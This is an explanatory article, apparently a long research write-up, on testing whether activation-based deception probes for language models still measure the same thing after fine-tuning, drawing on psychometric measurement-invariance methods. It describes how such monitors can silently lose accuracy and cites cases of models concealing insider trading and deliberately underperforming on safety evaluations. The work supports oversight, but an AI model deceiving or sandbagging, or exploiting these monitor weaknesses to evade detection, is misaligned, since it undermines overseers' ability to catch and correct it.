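# Testing whether deception probes measure the same thing across fine-tuned versions of a model

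## Deception probes and what post-training changes

A deception probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to compute a score for how deceptive the model is being. Researchers build these probes because a model that conceals its reasons may produce an answer that looks harmless, so a monitor that sees only the text can miss the deception.

Developers fit a deception probe on one checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) and then usually continue training the model. After the update, the probe still scores every response on the same scale, but a given score may no longer mean the same thing. Psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires. Before they compare anxiety scores from two countries, they test for measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing, in the same units, in both places. These tests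 can be adapted to a probe used on two checkpoints. What the tests need to detect depends on how the probe computes its score and how further training changes the activations it reads.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its own result to it. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each activation holds 8,192 numbers. An activation can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*), so the activations over a response can contain information from anywhere in the prompt, including an instruction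 to deceive.

A linear probe turns these activations into one number. Take an episode, which is one prompt with the model's response, and pick a layer. Let x₁ to xₙ be the activations at the n tokens of interest. The score is

s = w · (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation, and b is a fixed offset. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use this form as their baseline. They squash the result to a value between 0 and 1 and raise a flag when it exceeds a threshold. A probe together with its threshold makes a detector. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the score is the distance that the average activation lies along it. Movement at right angles to w leaves the score exactly where it was.

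To find w and b, researchers collect activations from episodes labeled honest or deceptive and run a logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until deceptive episodes score high and honest ones low. A cruder method uses the difference between the two classes' mean activations as w.

Researchers choose the layer by experiment, and layers near the middle of the model tend to work best. The choice of tokens also matters, because averaging over many tokens can hide a short signal. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind planted requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts padded with whole code repositories, and their linear probe missed 99% of them when it averaged over tokens. When they instead took the peak of a moving average, the probe missed under 2% but flagged almost 14% of ordinary long prompts. Those figures are for harmful requests, but a deception probe that averages over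 a long response has the same weakness in principle.

### The running example

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) fitted the best-known deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using two training sets. In the first, the model is instructed to be either honest or dishonest, and the same true scientific fact follows in both cases. Because the responses are identical, the regression can only pick up the instruction's effect on the activations. The second set consists of short role-playing scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive somebody.

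von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt both probes and describe the details. For the instruction-based probe, every token of the fact except the last five counts as a training example. Choosing the layer by accuracy on held-out training data would have led to layer 4. They took layer 22 instead, because the probe did best there on a separate set of deceptive role-plays, a procedure in line with the original one.

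We can use ten invented scores to define the few quantities needed to judge such a probe. Suppose five honest episodes score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and five deceptive episodes score 4.5, 5.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5.

AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive episode scores above a random honest one. Here the deceptive episode scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs (the exception is 4.5 against 5), so AUROC is 0.96. A value of 0.5 would mean that the probe does no better than chance. The second quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory. It is the distance between the two class means divided by their shared standard deviation. The means are 3 and 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.41 in each class, so d′ is about 2.5.

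Neither quantity involves a threshold. At a threshold of 4.8, the detector flags one honest episode in five, a false-alarm rate of 20%, and catches four of the five deceptive ones. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the share of deceptive episodes caught.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for their probe on their test settings. In one setting the model, acting as a stock trader, conceals insider trading; in another it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged its performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

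The two results are less consistent than they seem. If honest and deceptive scores both follow bell curves of equal width, then AUROC equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.96 then corresponds to a d′ of 2.5, and a threshold that flags 1% of the same honest episodes would catch only about 56% of the deceptive ones. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the likelier reason for the gap is that the AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones from the test settings, while the 1% is measured on everyday chat. An honest answer about a suspicious trade may well score higher than a recipe does. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the kind of traffic as well as the checkpoint.

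There is also some doubt about what the probes' scores measure. Von Klinski and colleagues had models answer factual questions in personas such as a flat-earther. The instruction-based probe's AUROC was 0.86 when the true and false answers each followed their own prompt, but 0.44, worse than chance, when both followed the same persona prompt. The role-play probe's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.82. When the wrong answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it, the two probes scored 0.17 and 0.39, so their scores tracked obedience more than truth. These tests count any contradiction of the assistant's default beliefs as a lie, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to detect strategic deception, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the probes fail at their intended task. But the results suggest that the score mixes deception with whatever accompanied it in the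 probe's training data, and further training of the model can change that mixture.

### What post-training does to the activations

Post-training covers every change to a model's weights after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. It comes in several kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example dialogues. Preference optimization trains it to favor the better of two candidate answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common variant. Reinforcement learning rewards the model based on its whole attempt at a task. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs.

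None of these objectives includes the probe or directly constrains activations at its layer. Ordinary post-training rewards outputs, and many different activations can produce the same outputs. If developers carry a probe over unchanged (a frozen probe), four outcomes are possible.

Post-training can shift the mean activation. If every activation shifts by the same vector δ, every score shifts by w · δ. A small shift along w therefore changes the scores more than a large shift orthogonal to w, which leaves them unchanged.

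The direction that separates honest from deceptive episodes can rotate away from w. The gap between the class means along w then shrinks in proportion to the cosine of the angle, so a 60-degree rotation halves it.

Post-training can widen the spread of scores within each class without changing the means. This lowers d′, which measures the distance between the means in units of that spread.

The table applies each of these changes separately to the ten invented scores, keeping the threshold at 4.8. The honest scores do not change in the rotation case.

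| Change | AUROC | d′ | False-alarm rate | Deceptive episodes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 2.5 | 20% | 80% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.96 | 2.5 | 40% | 100% |
| Rotation by 60° | 0.76 | 1.2 | 20% | 40% |
| Spread doubles | 0.76 | 1.2 | 40% | 60% |

The shift in the second row doubles the false alarms but would not show up in AUROC. The false-alarm rate would not reveal the rotation, which halves the detection rate, so a team would need to track both metrics.

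The fourth possibility is that the model's behavior changes and the probe does not. Suppose the new checkpoint no longer tells the two most blatant lies, which scored 7.5 and 8.5. The detector gives the three remaining deceptive episodes the same scores as before, but its catch rate falls from four of five (80%) to two of three (67%).

Researchers only partly know which kinds of training cause which changes. Supervised fine-tuning on dialogues in a fixed format could plausibly shift the mean. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which DPO made a model less toxic without removing the vectors that promote toxic text. The model instead learned small offsets, spread over many places, that bypassed those vectors. Reinforcement learning can change the text itself. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement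 learning to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. A probe that averages over all generated tokens would then average over a different kind of writing. Distillation may be the hardest case, since the student model only has to match the teacher's outputs and can arrange its activations quite differently. If its activations have a different number of dimensions, w cannot be applied to them.

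Post-training seems to change how models represent some properties more than others. Du and colleagues compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the direction separating true from false statements barely changed, while the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed a lot. Deception could resemble either one. It presumably draws on what the model treats as true, which suggests its direction would be stable, but post-training also targets honesty directly, as it does refusal, which suggests the direction would change.

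Laubrock's experiments separate what a model represents from how it answers. He asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes told the two classes apart well, but post-training lowered the d′ of the models' own answers by 0.34 on average. In contrast, post-training improved answers about negated statements, such as a denial that a city lies in a certain country. Several base models had judged these poorly, although probes could read the truth almost perfectly. In the two models with checkpoints from every stage, the change in the authorship answers arose during supervised fine-tuning. Such a change would affect the labels used for a deception probe, because whether an answer counts as deceptive depends on how what the model writes relates to what it represents.

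The closest evidence on lying itself is discouraging. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested two activation probes, among other detectors, on 31 open-weight models. When a prompt told the model to lie, detection improved as models became more capable. On 13 models with hidden beliefs from fine-tuning, both probes performed much worse. The comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning on the activations, because detecting instructed lies may differ from detecting lies that result from training.

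### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each described activation probes in or around a commercial model, but all three accounts concern misuse by users, not deception by the model. Probes are attractive mainly because of their low cost. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it can score every token during generation, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out. Monitoring the text with a second language model adds expense and delay.

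Google DeepMind's research informed the probes that now screen for cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of errors, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system to prevent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. In a trial on live traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

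OpenAI introduced activation classifiers in July 2026 with two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. The classifiers can pause a response halfway and send it to a separate reasoning model, which releases or withholds it, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it monitors all tool-using work in the external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for misbehavior by the model itself, at "significant compute cost". A reliable deception probe would add little compute to this kind of monitoring.

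When deception is rare, a detector has to flag well under 1% of episodes, or most of its flags will be false alarms. Suppose one episode in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million episodes, a detector with a 95% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. At stricter thresholds, the number of false alarms depends on the far tail of the honest scores, so a small shift in their mean changes that number a great deal. Developers also change thresholds on purpose. Anthropic gave the cybersecurity classifiers of Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than those of earlier models and accepted more false positives as a result. A jump in alarms after a release can therefore come from a change in the policy, the users, the model or the probe.

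### Few labels after an update

OpenAI says in its system card that it is "continually iterating on our models." Its scores for released models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published earlier. Behavior also changes between versions. In tests by the evaluator Apollo Research, 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol included a remark that it might be undergoing an alignment evaluation, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint.

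Honest episodes from a new checkpoint are easy to get because nearly all ordinary traffic qualifies, so a team can remeasure the false-alarm rate within hours. Deceptive episodes are harder to get. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks confidently labeled examples even for a single checkpoint. Labeling an episode as strategic deception makes a claim about the model's beliefs and aims, which the usual ways of eliciting deception don't establish. A model in a fictional scenario may only be playing a part. A prompt may change what the model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is sincere. A model that misbehaves on a trigger phrase may be acting on reflex. Cooney and colleagues add that many existing models with trained-in deception do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say.

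Small samples also make the detector's catch rate hard to estimate. If a team labels 20 deceptive episodes from the new checkpoint and the detector catches 19, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 75% to nearly 100%.

Synthetic data helps in part. In November 2026, the research organization FAR.AI presented *SynthDeception*, a dataset of realistic scenarios in which AI agents act across many domains, for training and testing probes. A team can rerun such scenarios after every update, but it must then judge again whether the new checkpoint deceived anyone. Sometimes even the old training data is unavailable because a company has deleted it, privacy rules prevent moving it, or it belongs to an outside vendor. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) describes these cases and asks whether unlabeled neutral text is enough to transfer probes for safety, truthfulness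 and prompt injection from one model to another.

If a team still has the old labeled transcripts, it can run them through the new checkpoint and compare probe scores on identical text. This isolates the change in activations, but the new checkpoint might never have written that text.

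## A measurement model for probe scores

Running the same transcripts through two checkpoints shows whether a probe's scores changed. Deciding whether a score still means the same thing also requires a definition of "the same" and a measurement model specific enough to test. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure psychological traits, provides both. No published study appears to have run the full sequence of tests on a deception probe.

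### Meredith's definition

Psychometricians call the property they want to measure a construct. For an anxiety questionnaire the construct is anxiety, and for a deception probe it is deception. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the standard definition of measurement invariance and credits it to Mellenbergh. Write x for the score, η for the construct and g for the group that a case belongs to. The measurement is invariant if

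F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

where F is the distribution of scores. Among cases that are equal on the construct, the group makes no difference to the score. For a probe, the groups are checkpoints. Take all the episodes that are deceptive to the same degree, whichever checkpoint wrote them. The probe is invariant if the old checkpoint's episodes and the new checkpoint's episodes have the same distribution of scores.

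The definition allows the groups to differ on the construct. If the new checkpoint lies half as often, its average score will fall, but the probe can still be invariant because the fall comes from η. Invariance can also fail when two checkpoints have identical average scores, for instance if the new one lies less but all of its scores have drifted upward.

Invariance also depends on how finely one divides the cases. Meredith notes that a test that is invariant between the sexes may no longer be invariant when each sex is split by age. Similarly, a probe could be invariant between two checkpoints over all traffic but not for coding sessions, or for conversations in German.

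Researchers cannot observe η directly, so they cannot check the definition as it stands. Instead, they assume a simple relation between the construct and the score and test whether it holds.

### The linear factor model

The usual assumption is a straight line:

x = α + λη + ε

The intercept α is the expected score when the construct is zero. The loading λ is how much the score rises per unit of the construct, and ε is an error that averages zero. If the construct is temperature in Celsius, a Fahrenheit thermometer has an intercept of 32 and a loading of 1.8.

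Each question on a questionnaire has its own intercept, loading and error. Psychometricians call each observed score an indicator of the construct. The hidden η makes the indicators rise and fall together. Under the model, the covariance of two indicators j and k is λⱼλₖ times the variance of η, and the mean of indicator j is αⱼ plus λⱼ times the mean of η. Software searches for the parameter values that best reproduce the observed means and covariances. The method is called confirmatory factor analysis because researchers decide beforehand which indicators measure which construct, then check whether that assignment fits the data.

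With two groups, each group has its own set of parameters. Researchers test invariance by forcing more and more of these to be equal:

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it would mean for a set of probes |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The pattern of which indicators load on which construct | The same probes still respond to the same construct |
| Metric | The loadings as well | One more unit of deception adds as much to each score as before |
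| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Equally deceptive episodes have the same average score |
| Strict | The error variances as well | Scores scatter around that average as widely as before |

Meredith calls the scalar level "strong factorial invariance". At that level, every difference between the groups' average scores must come from the construct. A study that fits only covariances cannot test this, because intercepts affect only the means.

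Psychologists often stop at the scalar level because they want to compare the groups' averages on η, which the model has already separated from the error. A detector compares the raw score, error included, with a threshold. Meredith describes a similar problem in hiring: if scores are noisier in one group, equally qualified applicants from different groups have different chances of selection. Suppose honest scores follow a bell curve and the detector flags 1% of them. If the standard deviation of the error grows by a fifth and nothing else changes, it will flag 2.6%. Wu, Li and Zumbo's guide to cross-country comparisons treats strict invariance as necessary for comparing a construct between any groups, including the same respondents at different times.

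Each level's model is nested in the one before it, meaning that it is a special case of that model. Added constraints can't improve the fit, so we test whether they worsen it by more than chance would. The usual measure of misfit is a chi-squared statistic. If the added constraints hold and the sample is large, the increase in that statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of added constraints.

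Meredith illustrated this with the scores of 86 women and 71 men, aged about 53, on twelve cognitive tests. A model with three common abilities fitted well if it allowed a few differences between the sexes in individual tests. Forcing the leftover variances to be equal raised chi-squared by 8.04 for two constraints (p = 0.018). Also forcing the intercepts to be equal raised it from 143 to 191 for eight more constraints, and the model no longer fitted (p = 0.002). One of the unequal intercepts was for a test of general information. Meredith attributed the difference to the men's longer education, which would have raised their scores on this test beyond what the three abilities predicted.

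### Checkpoints as groups, episodes as cases

For probes, the groups in the model are the checkpoints, and the cases are the episodes, which correspond to the people who fill in a questionnaire. The indicators are several probes that differ in their training prompts, layer or token positions. Every probe scores every episode. The team fits all the probes on the old checkpoint and applies them unchanged to both checkpoints. Refitting them on the new checkpoint would also change w and b, so the test would compare two different instruments.

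The episodes have to vary in how deceptive they are. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave language models a 60-item personality questionnaire. When asked plainly, the models varied their answers too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperature settings (which make sampling more random). The researchers had to add variation, either by assigning the model a persona or by fixing its first answer. With that variation added, none of the models reproduced the five-factor structure found in people. If probes were tested only on honest traffic, their scores would still vary together, but because of something like topic or length, and the software would report that shared cause as a factor.

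One could also treat whole checkpoints as the cases and test scenarios as the items, as research on differences between models often does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) analyzes the answers of 25 models to 240 questionnaire items and finds five factors. The factors reappeared in a second half of the runs, but the structure was less stable when the researchers left out one model family at a time. In 4 of 17 such refits, at least one factor's similarity to the original fell below 0.90. The overall fit of the five-factor model was also below the usual standards.

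A developer who wants to compare versions of one model has far fewer than 25 cases, and these cases are not independent because each checkpoint descends from another. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe the same problem on a larger scale. A public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from a handful of pretrained ones, and nobody has established what a representative sample of models would be. They also list as an open problem whether a model should count as an individual or as a population. Using episodes as cases treats each checkpoint as a population of episodes. That seems reasonable for monitoring, which aims to judge episodes, but the results then hold only for episodes like those sampled and for the two checkpoints tested.

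The same paper argues that invariance cannot be taken for granted between models with different fine-tuning. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its score, but it would be odd to conclude that the model's general intelligence had risen. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which proposes a general framework for testing AI models, adds that a prompt meant to measure uncertainty in one model may measure refusal policy in another. Neither paper discusses probes, but a deception probe that also responds to role-play has the same weakness as MMLU, because training a model on fiction could raise the model's probe scores without making it more deceptive.

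### Intercepts and loadings as geometry

One can derive a linear probe's loading from the model's activations, whereas questionnaire researchers have to estimate loadings from answers because they can't look inside their respondents.

Let h be the average activation over the scored tokens of an episode. Assume that

h = μ + ηv + e

where μ is the average activation of honest episodes and v is the direction in which activations move as deception increases. The remainder e covers everything else that varies between episodes, such as topic, style and length. It averages zero and has covariance matrix Σ. Substituting this into the probe's formula, s = w · h + b, gives

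s = (w · μ + b) + (w · v)η + w · e

This is the linear factor model. The intercept is w · μ + b, the loading is w · v, and the error variance is wᵀΣw, the variance of e along the probe's direction. For a frozen probe, w and b are constant, so the three parameters change only when μ, v or Σ changes. A shift in the mean activation changes the intercept, a rotation of v changes the loading, and a wider spread in e changes the error variance.

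When η is 0 for honest episodes and 1 for deceptive ones, the parameters are easy to calculate. For the ten invented scores used earlier, the intercept is 3 (the honest mean), the loading is 3.5 (the gap between the class means) and the error variance is about 2. The distance d′ is the loading divided by the standard deviation of the error:

d′ = (w · v) / √(wᵀΣw)

The intercept does not appear in this formula, so changing it does not affect d′. d′ also stays the same if the loading and the error's standard deviation grow by the same factor. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so it does not change if all the scores are shifted equally or multiplied by the same positive number. For example, if the ten scores are multiplied by 1.5, AUROC is still 0.96 and d′ is still 2.5, but at the old threshold of 4.8 the detector flags two of the five honest episodes instead of one.

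The next table lists which parameters affect each statistic, assuming that the error variance is the same for honest and deceptive episodes.

| Statistic | Intercept | Loading | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, d′ | No | Yes, relative to the error | Yes, relative to the loading |
| Mean honest score | Yes | No | No |
| Gap between class means | No | Yes | No |
| Spread of honest scores | No | No | Yes |
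| False-alarm rate at a fixed threshold | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of deceptive episodes caught at a fixed threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Honest traffic alone is enough to estimate the intercept and the error variance. The loading needs deceptive episodes, which are the scarce ones.

The derivation assumes a single direction v, although deception may involve several. It also puts every nuisance into e and assumes that e averages zero. If the new checkpoint writes more fiction, and fiction moves activations along some direction u, the average contribution of u is no longer zero. The intercept then moves in proportion to w · u, even if the model represents both deception and fiction exactly as before. Meredith similarly concluded that biased items in tests of people probably reflect hidden traits irrelevant to the test's purpose.

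Without labels, a team also can't distinguish some changes in μ or v from changes in how deceptive the episodes are. If post-training moves μ by 0.2v, the equation for h is the same as if every episode had become 0.2 units more deceptive. If v becomes 20% shorter, the effect on unlabeled scores is the same as if episodes varied 20% less in deception. Adding more probes doesn't help, because they all read the same activations. The team needs either labels or anchors, which are test cases or indicators that it assumes behave the same on both checkpoints.

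### Why one probe isn't enough

Unlabeled scores from one probe have one mean and one variance per checkpoint, but the model has three unknowns for each probe (intercept, loading and error variance) even with the scale of η fixed, so infinitely many combinations fit perfectly. Labels solve this problem, as the calculation with the ten scores showed, but they do not test whether the probe and the labels reflect the same construct on both checkpoints. A probe that has come to respond to a nervous writing style would still have a positive loading if the labeled lies happened to be in that style.

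A single construct restricts how probe scores can covary, so a one-factor structure can be tested within a checkpoint if there are at least four probes. With three probes, the one-factor model has six parameters (three loadings and three error variances) to fit six variances and covariances, so it fits almost any data. With four, it has eight parameters to fit ten variances and covariances, so it can fail to fit.

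The probes also need to differ, because the model assumes that their errors are uncorrelated, and probes at the same layer read the same activations. The covariance between the errors of probes j and k is wⱼᵀΣwₖ, where wⱼ and wₖ are the probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation noise. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, the correlation between the errors would equal the cosine of the angle between the two probes. Two nearly parallel probes would then have nearly identical errors and count as one indicator. Real activations are noisier in some directions than in others, so the cosine is only a rough guide to how correlated the errors are.

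Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured such angles for evaluation-awareness probes, which are meant to detect whether a model represents its prompt as a test. Researchers build these probes by subtracting the average activation on prompts that resemble ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, crossed them to get 36 pairs, and wrapped the same task text in each. Two probes built from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Refitting a probe on new examples with the same prompts therefore adds almost no information, but changing the prompts changes the probe substantially.

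The wording also affected conclusions. Noël scored each probe by how far its AUROC departed from 0.5 at its best layer, then compared the scores across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Much more came from interactions, meaning that different wordings ranked the models differently. Adding test items would raise the reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.018 to at most 0.021, while adding wordings could raise it to 0.54. Noël estimates that a defensible comparison needs about nine wordings, on the generous assumption that the models differ as much as published results imply.

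These variance shares come from four models in one family. Later runs on two other families gave different magnitudes, but the wording mattered more than the items in all three families. Noël also built new probes for each model, so the results apply more directly to refitted probes than to frozen ones. For a frozen battery, they mainly indicate that a result from one wording may not hold for another.

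In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts that followed, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. A battery of probes that differ only in layer or token positions would therefore leave out the largest known source of variation.

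Natarajan and colleagues also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and correlated the resulting probes' scores across all their test responses. The probes fell into groups. Six, including evasion, exaggeration and white lie, had an average correlation of 0.85. Another six, including concealment and overt lie, averaged 0.53, three others averaged 0.59, and the counterfeit probe didn't group with any other. Probes for non-deceptive behavior, such as joking or role-play, formed a separate group. A model with one deception factor is probably too simple for these scores, and a realistic battery might need two or three factors. The correlations come from a single checkpoint, so they don't show whether the grouping would hold after further training.

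In one of the researchers' cases, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully. The probe with the default instructions flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies did not. The researchers suggest that the default probe may respond to whether an answer suits the assigned role. If post-training made a model more willing to break from such roles, the two probes' scores would diverge, and a team with only one of the probes could not detect this.

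Even a varied battery will have some correlated errors. Researchers can allow for these in the factor model by letting chosen pairs of errors correlate, which adds parameters, or by adding a second factor for what the probes share apart from deception. Including some probes of non-deceptive behavior would help identify the second factor.

### The same prompts on two checkpoints

The simplest multi-group model treats the groups as separate samples, such as women and men. But a team comparing two checkpoints will usually run the same prompts on both, so each prompt contributes two cases. Psychologists call this a repeated-measures design, as when one class takes the same test in spring and autumn.

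A prompt about tax law might raise one probe's score on both checkpoints for reasons unrelated to deception, in which case that probe's errors are correlated across checkpoints. Psychologists deal with this by fitting all occasions in one model and letting each item's errors correlate over time, as *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* does for four rounds of a questionnaire. For six probes and two checkpoints, the model has twelve indicators, two constructs (deception on the old checkpoint and on the new one) and six error correlations, one for each probe.

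Leaving these correlations out can change the results considerably. In *Social Emotional Learning Competencies in Belize Children*, the correlation between two measurements of children's respect for their teacher was 0.12 when the model included correlated errors and 0.59 when it didn't. The second estimate was higher because it counted stable quirks of the items as stability in the children. With probes, the same mistake would make the two checkpoints appear to deceive on the same prompts when only the measurement errors are correlated.

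Treating repeated prompts as separate samples could also hide a real shift in the intercept. Suppose a team scores the same 200 honest prompts on both checkpoints, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.41 on each. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference in means is 0.14, and a shift of 0.2 could easily be due to chance. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the true standard error is 0.06, and the same shift is more than three standard errors from zero.

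The pairing is closest when both checkpoints process identical transcripts, because the text doesn't vary. If each checkpoint writes its own response, the old one can lie and the new one can answer honestly, so the pair shares a prompt but not a value of η. Prompts generated from a common template also need care, because a hundred variations on one insider-trading story are closer to one independent case than to a hundred.

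### Cutoffs from questionnaire research

When samples are large, the chi-squared test rejects almost any constraint. With 100,000 honest episodes per checkpoint, an intercept shift of 0.02 error standard deviations would make the two means differ by more than four standard errors, even if the samples were treated as separate. Yet if scores follow a bell curve, that shift would raise the false-alarm rate only from 1% to about 1.05%.

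Researchers therefore look at changes in fit indices, which depend less on sample size. The most common is the comparative fit index (CFI). It measures the proportion of misfit that the fitted model removes relative to a baseline model in which no indicators correlate, so a perfect fit has a CFI of 1. Another is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which measures misfit per degree of freedom. Under a widely used rule, invariance holds if adding a set of constraints lowers the CFI by no more than 0.01 and raises the RMSEA by no more than 0.015. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) uses these limits, from a 2007 paper by Chen, to compare human answers with answers simulated by a language model.

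The limits come largely from simulations of questionnaire-like data. Researchers dispute them even for questionnaires, and proposals for the largest acceptable fall in CFI range from 0.002 to 0.02. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes*, a study of a dental questionnaire for young children, uses a limit of 0.01 but acknowledges that there is no consensus on indices or cutoffs.

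There is more reason for doubt with probes, because their scores can correlate far more strongly than answers to different questions usually do. Strong correlations make the baseline model fit very badly, and since CFI measures misfit relative to that baseline, serious problems can look small. Suppose six equally good probes correlate at 0.85, like the tightest group found by Natarajan and colleagues, and half of the test episodes are deceptive. Post-training then raises one probe's intercept by 0.6 error standard deviations. By a rough calculation, the CFI falls by about 0.01, which is just within the usual limit. But if that probe's threshold flagged 1% of honest episodes on the old checkpoint, it will flag about 4% on the new one, which is a serious failure for a company that screens millions of conversations.

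Questionnaire answers tend to spread fairly evenly around an average, but probe scores on a test set may form two clusters, one for honest episodes and one for deceptive ones. If they do, the correlations between probes, and therefore the CFI, depend on the proportion of deceptive episodes the team included.

A team could instead set its own limits by repeatedly splitting the old checkpoint's episodes into random halves and running the whole sequence of tests on each pair. This would show how much the indices vary when nothing has changed. The team could then simulate the smallest change in intercept, loading or error variance that would push the detector's error rates beyond an acceptable level, and check whether the tests would detect that change.

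## Telling a changed model from a changed probe

Suppose a developer updates a model, runs a set of frozen probes on the new checkpoint's traffic, and finds that every probe's mean score has risen by 0.4. The new checkpoint may be deceiving people more, training may have shifted the activations in a way that raises every score, or both. Scoring more traffic would give a more precise estimate of the increase but wouldn't show what caused it.

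### One unknown too many

In the factor model, the mean score of probe j on a checkpoint is αⱼ + λⱼκ, where αⱼ is the intercept, λⱼ the loading and κ the average level of deception. The zero point of κ is arbitrary, so let κ be zero on the old checkpoint, and assume for now that the loadings have not changed. After the update,

rise in mean score = shift in αⱼ + λⱼ × rise in κ

Six probes give six of these equations with seven unknowns, the six intercept shifts and the rise in κ. A seventh probe would add one equation and one unknown, so there would still be one more unknown than equations. For any assumed rise in κ, some set of intercept shifts reproduces the scores exactly.

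The way out is to assume that something stayed the same and use it as an anchor. Take three probes, A, B and C, with loadings of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, whose means have each risen by 0.4. The answer depends on the anchor:

| Assumed unchanged | Rise in average deception | Shift in A's intercept | Shift in B's intercept | Shift in C's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's intercept | 0.80 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
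| B's intercept | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| C's intercept | 0.27 | +0.27 | +0.13 | 0 |
| Average deception | 0 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

All four rows fit the means perfectly.

If only deception had changed, the three mean scores would have risen in the ratio 1:2:3, so equal rises show that at least two intercepts moved. But a 1:2:3 rise would not show that only deception had changed, because a shift of all activations along the deception direction would produce the same ratio. Questionnaire researchers often assume that most items have stayed the same and look for the few that changed. That assumption is riskier with probes, because one shift in the activations can affect all of them at once.

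If the loadings may have changed as well, the unit of κ is also undetermined. Setting it requires anchors at two known levels of deception, such as a set of honest cases and a set of deceptive cases.

### What each anchor assumes

Test cases make better anchors than probes, because people can often say how deceptive a case is without consulting any probe.

The simplest choice is to have both checkpoints read the same fixed text. Hollowell (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. All six models read the same 205,200 short stories as plain text, and Hollowell compared their directions for 171 emotions.

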